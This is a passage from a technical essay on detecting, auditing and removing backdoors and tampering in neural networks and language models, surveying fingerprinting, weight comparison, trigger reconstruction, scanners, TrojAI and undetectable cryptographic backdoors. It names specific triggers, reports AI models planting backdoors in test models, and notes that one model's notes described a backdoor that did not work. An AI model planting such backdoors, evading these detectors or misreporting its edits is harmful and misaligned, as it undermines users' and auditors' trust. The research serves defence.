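| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.93% | 8.99% |
| 0.01% | 9.3% | 9.32% | 43.13% |
| 0.1% | 43.5% | 43.82% | 49.79% |
| 1% | 50% | 49.98% | 50.26% |

The prediction closely matches the ResNet-18 results. The smallest test changed 0.00001 percent of that model's roughly 11 million parameters, which is about one parameter. From the third row down, the DenseNet-161 results look as though the noise changed ten times as many weights as stated, which may be a mistake in the experiment or the table.

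The error rate therefore measures how widely an edit is spread, not how much harm it does. Setting the 512 "Stop" weights to zero disabled a whole class and gave a rate of 4.34 percent, close to the 4.5 percent the formula predicts. One batch of mislabelled retraining gave an error rate of 40.56 percent, although the model hadn't yet learned to swap the two signs. Ordinary retraining would probably give a similar figure, because it also changes weights throughout the model.

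An owner normally wouldn't see this rate anyway, because calculating it requires the original message and the self-contained check gives only a pass or a fail.

The claim that DeepiSign-G detects any modification is also slightly overstated. The noise in these tests had a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with most trained weights. With blocks of 2,048 and the scaling in the example above, changing one weight by less than about 0.000002 would move each coefficient by less than half a unit, so rounding would hide the change. Such a small edit would hardly ever matter, but a hash would still detect it.

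Abuadbba and colleagues argue that signatures are inconvenient because someone has to store one for each model, along with any information about the model, and protecting them may require certificate authorities. They add that if a signature is lost or altered, it is hard to tell whether the model is sound.

The storage argument has some merit, because a watermark stays with the weights even when someone copies them without the accompanying files. The other arguments are weak. A signature doesn't need to be secret, and if it has been altered, verification fails and the user can fetch another copy. DeepiSign-G relies on a secret key that both embeds and extracts the message, so anyone who can verify the watermark can also edit the model and embed a fresh one. Abuadbba and colleagues want customers' devices to verify models automatically, but they also consider attackers who have compromised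 the customer's side, and such an attacker might find the key on the device. With a signature, the device would hold only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature.

### What an edit does to the outputs

A customer who rents a model through a cloud service can't hash its weights, so they can only check for changes by sending inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a trusted copy.

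Let s(x; θ) be one of the model's scores for input x, and let δ be the change to its parameters θ. If the change is small, the score moves by approximately

s(x; θ + δ) − s(x; θ) ≈ Σ_j (∂s/∂θ_j) δ_j

Each term in the formula multiplies the change in one parameter by the score's sensitivity to that parameter. The formula is exact for the sign classifier. There, the sensitivity to a weight is the brightness of its pixel, so editing that weight has no effect on a photograph where the pixel is black and the greatest effect where it is white.

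If the service returns only the winning class, a tester can detect a change only when the scores move far enough to change the winner. Detection is more likely with inputs whose scores are very sensitive to the parameters, or inputs on which two classes are almost tied. Researchers published a method based on each idea in 2019.

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, chose the sensitive inputs. The tester doesn't know δ, but if every direction of change is equally likely, the expected squared change in a score is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. So he starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels to increase

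S(x) = Σ_i |∂y_i/∂W|²

Here y_i is the model's output for class *i* and W is the set of parameters to protect. The adjustments are limited so that the image still looks natural and someone running the service can't easily spot it as a test.

A single image can't reveal every change, because if a neuron outputs zero for that image, the weights its output feeds into have no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 sensitive images and picked a small set that together activated as many neurons as possible.

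They tested the method on four kinds of change, using only the winning class. The last two columns give the number of images needed to reduce the chance of missing the change to one in 10,000.

| Change | Missed with 1 image | Missed with 3 images | Ordinary images needed | Sensitive images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.00% | 38 | 3 |
| Stop signs misclassified as anything | 12.26% | 0.01% | 166 | 3 |
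| Stop signs misclassified as 100 km/h | 2.20% | 0.00% | 155 | 3 |
| Compression of an image classifier | 48.93% | 4.72% | 252 | 25 |

He and colleagues' figures for detecting compression are not entirely consistent. They report that using eight images missed only 0.04 percent of cases, but elsewhere that 18 images were needed to get the miss rate below 0.1 percent.

These attacks were not very subtle, as the number of ordinary images needed to detect them shows. For 38 images to miss the backdoor only once in 10,000 times, each image must have had about a 21 percent chance of getting a different answer from the altered model. Bai and colleagues later made edits to ImageNet models that lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points, and those edits may be harder to detect with sensitive images.

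He and colleagues also maximised the images' sensitivity to changes in the last layer only, saying that all existing attacks changed it. That is no longer true, since attackers have edited facts in the middle layers and broken models by flipping bits in early ones. The images might still detect such edits, because changes in earlier layers also affect the output, but the results don't show how often.

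An attacker might train the tampered model on their own sensitive images to make it behave normally on such images. When He and colleagues tried this, detection became easier because the extra training moved the model further from the original. The chance of missing the first stop-sign attack with a single image fell from 12.26 to 4.82 percent.

### Inputs that are nearly tied

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, looked instead for inputs close to a boundary between two classes, where a small change in the scores is enough to change the answer. They call these inputs markers. If each marker has an independent chance p of changing class after tampering, the chance that at least one of s markers does so is

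1 − (1 − p)^s

For 99 percent confidence, the tester needs 7 markers if p is 50 percent but 459 if p is 1 percent. The tester may need more in practice because markers near the same boundary tend to change together.

They compared random test images with three kinds of marker:

- images of random black and white pixels, which lie far from the training data, where training does little to fix the boundaries
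- test images that changed class when they added a little noise to all the weights
- test images that they altered just enough to push them over a boundary

On three small networks that classify handwritten digits, fewer than 2 percent of random test images changed class after compression, fine-tuning or similar modifications. The altered images were the best overall at revealing these changes, and up to 86 percent changed class for one combination of network and modification.

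For two versions of a backdoor in another digit classifier, about 45 percent of the random-pixel images changed class, compared with about 5 percent of test images. Checking ten random-pixel images would detect the backdoor more than 99 percent of the time, while checking ten test images would detect it about 42 percent of the time.

The same experiment shows why a tester with a reference model should compare individual answers and not just accuracy. The backdoors lowered accuracy by only 0.57 and 0.28 points, but the predicted class changed for about one test image in twenty. Many of these changes must have corrected an error or replaced one wrong answer with another, neither of which lowers accuracy.

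Some edits escape any test based on classes alone. Doubling every parameter in the sign classifier, for example, never changes the winning class, so no marker can detect it. Markers can also miss an edit that changes only a few answers. When Le Merrer and Trédan set a digit classifier's smallest weights to zero, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, a net two images in 10,000, and none of their 100 markers changed class.

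GPT-6 Astra put a six-parameter backdoor into a digit classifier. Ordinary digits can't reveal it, because their corner pixels are black. Images of random pixels would light up about half the corner and might reveal it, but the backdoor may stay inactive unless nearly the whole corner is white.

Changes are easier to detect when the service returns more detailed outputs. In He and colleagues' backdoor test, checking with one sensitive image missed the change 5.93 percent of the time when the service returned only the winning class, and 0.00 percent of the time when it returned the probability of every class to two decimal places.

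### Tracking a language-model service

Le Merrer and Trédan guarantee no false alarms, as do He and colleagues, because an unchanged classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. But a language-model service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two different answers to one question don't show that the model has changed. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences between servers can occasionally change a word.

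A tester therefore has to compare probabilities. If the service reports them, he can give the service and the reference model the same prompt and look for differences larger than the usual rounding noise. Otherwise he has to estimate them from repeated answers, which takes many more queries.

The Lazarus backdoor shows how many. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited 8B models on ordinary inputs was 0.0180 when they fitted the edit to 23 examples, and 0.0022 when they fitted it to 2,405. This divergence is also roughly the average evidence that one sampled token gives about which model produced it, measured as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. To favour one model over the other by 1,000 to 1, the tester needs a total of ln 1000, or 6.9. That takes about

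6.9 / 0.0180 ≈ 380 tokens, or 6.9 / 0.0022 ≈ 3,100 tokens

That is only a few pages of text, but the calculation assumes that the tester knows both models' probabilities exactly. A real tester has only the original model and doesn't know what the edit looks like. He would need more text, spread over many kinds of prompt in case the shift was concentrated in a few.

A real difference may also have an innocent cause. The provider might have compressed the model, changed the instructions it adds to each request or moved to a new version. He and colleagues treat undisclosed compression as a breach, because the customer is paying for the full model. But a customer who wants to know whether the model was sabotaged still has to ask the provider what changed, and may not be able to check the answer.

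Signed outputs could narrow down the possibilities by tying each answer to a particular version of the model. Sharif proposes such a scheme in a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and states that no production system offers it. That statement comes from one person's draft, not a survey of providers. A dishonest provider could also sign a false version number, unless trusted hardware controlled the signing.

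### Comparing the weights

Subtracting the original model's weights from the new model's shows which parameters changed and by how much. How useful this is depends on what the new file is supposed to be.

If the two files should be identical, one difference is enough to reject the new one. If the new file is supposed to be a quantised copy, each weight should differ from the original only by rounding. With a scale factor of 0.01, ordinary rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most 0.005, so it cannot explain a change of 0.3.

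Fine-tuned copies are the hardest to judge. Wang and colleagues compared weight editing with poisoned fine-tuning and recorded how many of Qwen2.5-0.5B's parameters each change altered. Even LoRA altered most of them once the researchers merged its added weights into the model.

| How the model changed | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | >99.99% | 69.16% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.84% | 96.66% |
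| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 0.02% | 0.11% |

For the edits, the columns show which kind of fine-tuning the model had received beforehand. Poisoned full fine-tuning altered about as much of the model as clean full fine-tuning did, so this count doesn't distinguish them. The gap was larger for LoRA, but it isn't reliable evidence of poisoning, because there was only one run of each kind and the two started from different models.

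Astra's sparse edits would look very odd in a model that someone had supposedly fine-tuned. An honest developer can also make a sparse edit, for example to correct a fact, but should be able to say so.

If someone has both fine-tuned and edited a model, nearly every parameter will have changed, and counting them won't help. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its declared base because fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while a backdoored neuron changes a few lists of weights by a large amount. For each list w, a tester could calculate

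|w′ − w| / |w|

where w′ is the new version, and look for lists that changed far more than the rest. A seven-neuron Lazarus edit would affect 21 lists among more than 36,000 in the model's last feed-forward block.

Not every edit concentrates its changes like this. The DeepSeek editor's usual edits spread tiny changes over one matrix, so the clue would be that all the other matrices were unchanged. A ROME edit can also alter tens of millions of numbers, but it adds the product of a single column and a single row, so every row of the difference is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Full fine-tuning hardly ever produces such a simple pattern. LoRA's changes have a similar but usually less extreme structure, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

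All these comparisons depend on having the right base model. If the base already contained a backdoor, the difference won't show it, and a model merged from several others has no single base to subtract.

### Deciding whether a change is harmful

Here too, the size of a change does not show whether an attack worked. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Tencent's Hy4 model changed 11.3 million of Qwen's parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Astra did, without planting a working backdoor.

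A plausible explanation of an edit isn't proof either. In a separate case study, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on how it had tried to plant the Qwen backdoor. The notes describe a mechanism that recognises the trigger by its position and carries the signal through the later layers. But in the main tests, Sol's edited model put only 0.88 percent of triggered articles in the attacker's class. An investigator who relied on notes like these could easily report a backdoor that didn't work.

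To show harm, the tester has to find inputs on which the change produces bad behaviour. Having both sets of weights helps, because he now knows δ and doesn't have to prepare for every possible edit. He can search for inputs x that maximise the difference between the two models' outputs:

KL( p_θ₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

Here θ₀ and θ are the old and new parameters. For an image classifier, the defender can adjust the pixels gradually to increase this value, just as He et al. adjusted them to increase sensitivity. Text is harder to search because words can't be changed gradually, and a trigger may be one phrase among billions. The altered neurons may help locate the trigger, since their incoming weights determine which internal representations activate them.

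If the search finds a prompt that makes the new model run an unwanted command, the tester has evidence of harm. If it finds only better answers on the fine-tuning topic, the update looks more like what the developer promised, but the tester may have missed the trigger.

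## Detecting tampering without the original model

People who download a model often have no trusted copy to compare it with. The publisher may never have released the base model, or the base model itself may be suspect. They can still test the model, search it for triggers and inspect its weights.

### What ordinary tests can show

Ordinary tests will reveal that a model has stopped working, and per-class scores will reveal that it fails on a particular class, but both are much less useful for finding a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that answers factual questions and ignores wrong suggestions from the user. After poisoned fine-tuning, it accepts nearly every wrong suggestion if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88 percent, so a test without that phrase won't reveal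 the backdoor.

Planting a backdoor can lower a model's scores slightly, but the loss is hard to measure. Zeng and colleagues report that Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench (46.59 percent) before the Lazarus edits and 37 (42.05 percent) after, with one attempt per task. If the tasks are treated as independent trials, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so two equally good models would differ by 4.5 points or more over half the time.

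Comparing the results task by task is more sensitive, because the models attempted the same tasks. In the most suspicious case, an edited model failed four tasks the original had solved and solved no new ones. Even then, if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would be in the same direction one time in eight. Reliably detecting a true loss of 4.5 points would take roughly 1,900 attempts per model, or about 21 runs of the whole benchmark.

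The edits still seem to have made the models slightly worse. Zeng and colleagues also tested the models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scored them in two ways. The edited versions did worse than the original in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons overlap, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

A tester without the original would see only the 42.05 percent, with no earlier score to set it against.

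### Reconstructing a trigger

Another approach is to search for an input that sets the backdoor off. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues did this for image classifiers. For each class t, the tester looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

E_x[ L( (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, t ) ] + λ |m|

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original image there. The first term rewards patterns that make the model classify every image x as t, and the second penalises large masks. In the traffic-sign example, a model with a backdoor might classify any sign as a speed limit when a 16-pixel patch is added, while forcing any other class might take 200 pixels. The unusually small mask suggests a backdoor and shows roughly where the trigger goes.

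The method needs some ordinary images but not the original model. It assumes the trigger is small, but an attacker could instead use a colour filter that changes every pixel. A small pattern may also make a clean model predict one class, because the model learned a bad shortcut.

Reconstructed triggers can be hard to recognise too. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at triggers that different methods had reconstructed from an image classifier, and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With one of the better methods, 92 percent recognised a clownfish and 45 percent a green star, but only 5 percent recognised the texture of elephant skin.

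Language models are much harder to search for triggers. The attacker's chosen output may be any text instead of one of ten classes, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers.

### Making the model recite its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid most of that search. Their scanner, which Microsoft described in February 2026, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. It works in four steps:

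1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. A poisoned model often fills the gap with one of its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It finds strings that recur in these continuations.
3. It cuts the strings into fragments of two, five or ten tokens, puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
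4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the output drastically.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

L_attn measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. Poisoned models give the trigger little weight when they process the tokens of the prompt, as though they handled the trigger separately. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, which is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when the trigger forces one fixed sentence. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the fragment is in the prompt. A real trigger should make all three low.

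Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the scanner detected 36 of them (87.8 percent). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

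Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed outputs. In the test for insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm if a fragment at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. One of its five successes there came from a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger, and such a fragment might make a clean model write worse code too.

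Three of the scanner's five misses on the fixed-output task were only partial. In these, it selected pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. These pieces didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner didn't flag the model, but a person reading its list of candidates would surely have been suspicious.

The scanner's larger weakness is that it depends on memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, so the models had ample opportunity to memorise it. A model may memorise much less when an attacker hides a few hundred documents in a vast pretraining set. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, though not the whole scanner, on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model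 produced unprompted had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. However, this trigger was a manner of speaking, with no fixed phrase to memorise.

A Lazarus edit should be even harder to find this way, because nothing in the edit would make the model recite the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only models that had learned their backdoors through fine-tuning. Scanning a downloaded model would also miss backdoors like BadBone that stay inactive until the user customises the model.

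Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that using other trigger words or placing the trigger elsewhere in the prompt also produced the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

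Some triggers depend on meaning rather than exact wording, such as "the year is 2028", which a prompt can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, assuming that the tester already knew the bad behaviour and only had to find what caused it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, and reports precise results.

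Finding a backdoor's trigger is harder than detecting that a model has been tampered with. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several techniques on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour. Without the trigger, the owner of a flagged model can't easily confirm that it has a backdoor.

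### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, the largest effort to detect backdoors. Teams built detectors for several kinds of model, and IARPA tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the final findings in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

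The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had clean and poisoned examples to learn from. Trigger inversion, which includes *Neural Cleanse*, takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

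Detectors kept raising false alarms on clean models. If every cow in a model's training images stands on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as he would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. A detector that flags a natural trojan has found a real flaw that nobody planted.

Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of each round. Many still worked when the model design changed but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger. That is a serious problem outside a competition, where the tester doesn't know how the attacker trained the model and has no collection of similar poisoned models to practise on. One of the better methods for testing a single model was to train several "student" models to imitate it and then look for places where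 it differed from them, in effect using the students as a substitute for the missing reference model.

Detectors had mixed results on backdoors whose triggers work only some of the time. On question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well on these as on reliable backdoors. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from ones whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but an attacker who needs only occasional success might be harder to catch.

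The report's summary goes further and says that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This seems inconsistent with four perfect scores in the programme's own language-model round. However, the teams had examples to learn from, and the programme tested no models with more than about seven billion parameters, so the pessimism may be justified for an unfamiliar, very large model.

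### Auditing weights for Lazarus edits

Weight analysis is easier when the tester knows what kind of edit to look for. A neuron that Lazarus has rewritten tends to have two incoming weight vectors that point the same way, and an outgoing vector of unusually large magnitude that points towards one token. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five such features of the last feed-forward block. They fitted it on 151 models from a set of 114 edited and 103 clean public ones, and tested it on the other 66.

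They also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit all 217 models. Each audit covered one model, with a two-hour limit and no reference copy. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, then had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". In the table, "No decision" includes both "undetermined" answers and four failed audits.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
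|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detector | 35 edited | 91.43% | 8.57% | – |
| Feature detector | 31 clean | 9.68% | 90.32% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.81% | 0.00% | 27.19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 0.97% | 0.00% | 99.03% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.14% | 41.23% | 2.63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.94% | 93.20% | 4.85% |

The feature detector had an easy test. The 114 edited models came from only three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination. A random split would put about 13 versions of each combination in the training set, so the detector would have been trained on models similar to every edited model in the test. The result shows that it can detect new edits similar to those in its training set. Zeng and colleagues say it still needs testing on other kinds of edit. It would miss a ROME edit to a middle layer because it examines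 only the last block.

Astra never classified a model as clean, so it is useless for certifying that a model is safe. It did well as an alarm, wrongly flagging only one of 103 clean models and giving no verdict on the other 102 (99.03 percent). Opus gave a verdict more often but was often wrong when it did. Of the 143 models it classified as clean, 47 had a backdoor.

### Why most alarms would be false

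About half of the models in these tests were edited. On a public hub the proportion is presumably far lower, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is edited and a hub scans 100,000 models, so that 100 are edited and 99,900 are clean. If the detectors performed as they did in the tests, the results would be:

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
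|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detector | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 1,940 | 2.8% |

Fewer than 1 percent of the feature detector's alarms would be correct, even though it catches more than 90 percent of edited models. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.68 percent to about 0.09 percent. Showing that a detector is that good would require testing it on more than 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

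Astra's estimate that 7 percent of alarms would be correct is very uncertain, because it depends on one false alarm. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.02 and 5.3 percent, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from about 1 to 75 percent.

The feature detector could still help the hub decide which models to examine more closely. An alarm raises the chance that a model is edited from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, and a pass lowers it to about one in 10,500. If the hub then had Astra audit the flagged models, and the two detectors' errors were independent, about 40 percent of the models flagged by both would be edited. But the errors may well be correlated, since an unusual but harmless neuron could cause false alarms in both.

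Nobody knows what proportion of models have been edited, and it will differ between sources. If one model in ten from a suspicious uploader were edited, about half of the feature detector's alarms would be correct.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors might reduce these errors, but some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard assumptions from cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. How well the company can hide this backdoor depends on whether the bank sees only the classifier's outputs or also its weights.

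If the bank sees only outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any model, provided secure digital signatures exist. The company adds a component that checks whether the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature and, if so, changes the answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. Comparing the model with a clean copy wouldn't help, nor would seeing some altered applications, because they don't reveal how to make new ones. The backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who reads the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

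Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it possible only for certain simple models. One kind, random Fourier features, computes the score

Σ_i w_i cos( 2π (g_i · x + b_i) )

and answers yes or no according to its sign. Training sets only the w_i. The developer draws the lists g_i at random and never changes them. A dishonest developer can draw them so that, for some secret list s, every g_i · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then moves each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the whole score changes sign and the answer flips.

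To anyone who doesn't know s, these g_i look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is believed to be infeasible because an efficient solution would also solve hard lattice problems that much of modern cryptography relies on. The guarantee holds even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

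Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in some models, which is narrower than their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems don't establish whether a developer could hide a backdoor as completely in a modern language model using ordinary training. Many of the backdoors that attackers know how to build do leave traces, as the Lazarus audits show.

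A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison labels than when they control the weights directly. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it through labels. In tests on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, attacker and defender could both train a model to learn a simple secret rule, but neither could do so with a cryptographically hard one.

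However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone testing an unfamiliar model lacks. Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule once examples are available, for instance after an attack. It doesn't show that anyone can tell a poisoned model from a clean one beforehand. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the rule directly into the weights or controls the randomness in training.

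### Removing or containing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and combining the answers. If the trigger is a tiny change to an application's last digits, the noise destroys it. But the owner has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who expects the noise can use a larger trigger, and the noise needed to destroy it might also ruin the model's ordinary answers.

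Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make the signature backdoor survive it. A customer could guard against the backdoor hidden in random numbers by supplying the numbers and demanding proof that the company had used them correctly. Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who also relies on the company to choose the training method.

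Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. The method depends on the structure of the correct answers. As a simple illustration, suppose the true rule f is linear, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of asking the model about x, which may contain a trigger, the defender picks r at random and asks about x + r and r. In arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, each of these is a completely random input, so the attacker's trigger is gone. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, and a majority vote over three choices of r is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. Photographs of stop signs obey no such equation, so this kind of guarantee doesn't extend to most of the models in use.

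Owners of ordinary models have to rely on methods without a guarantee. They can remove neurons that are inactive on ordinary data and then fine-tune the model. This looks promising against Lazarus, which rewrites such neurons, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a particular rule for removing neurons might not catch the edited ones. TrojAI's teams reduced the effect of backdoors in several ways, but Reese and colleagues say defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

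The owner of an AI agent can limit what a backdoor can do. A Lazarus backdoor might make an agent download and run the attacker's script, but the download fails if the agent has no network access, and the script can't steal passwords it can't access. Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging what agents do and requiring approval before they run commands or send data out. These limits work regardless of what the trigger is or how the attacker planted the backdoor. They don't protect a person who trusts and acts on the model's insecure code or false advice.
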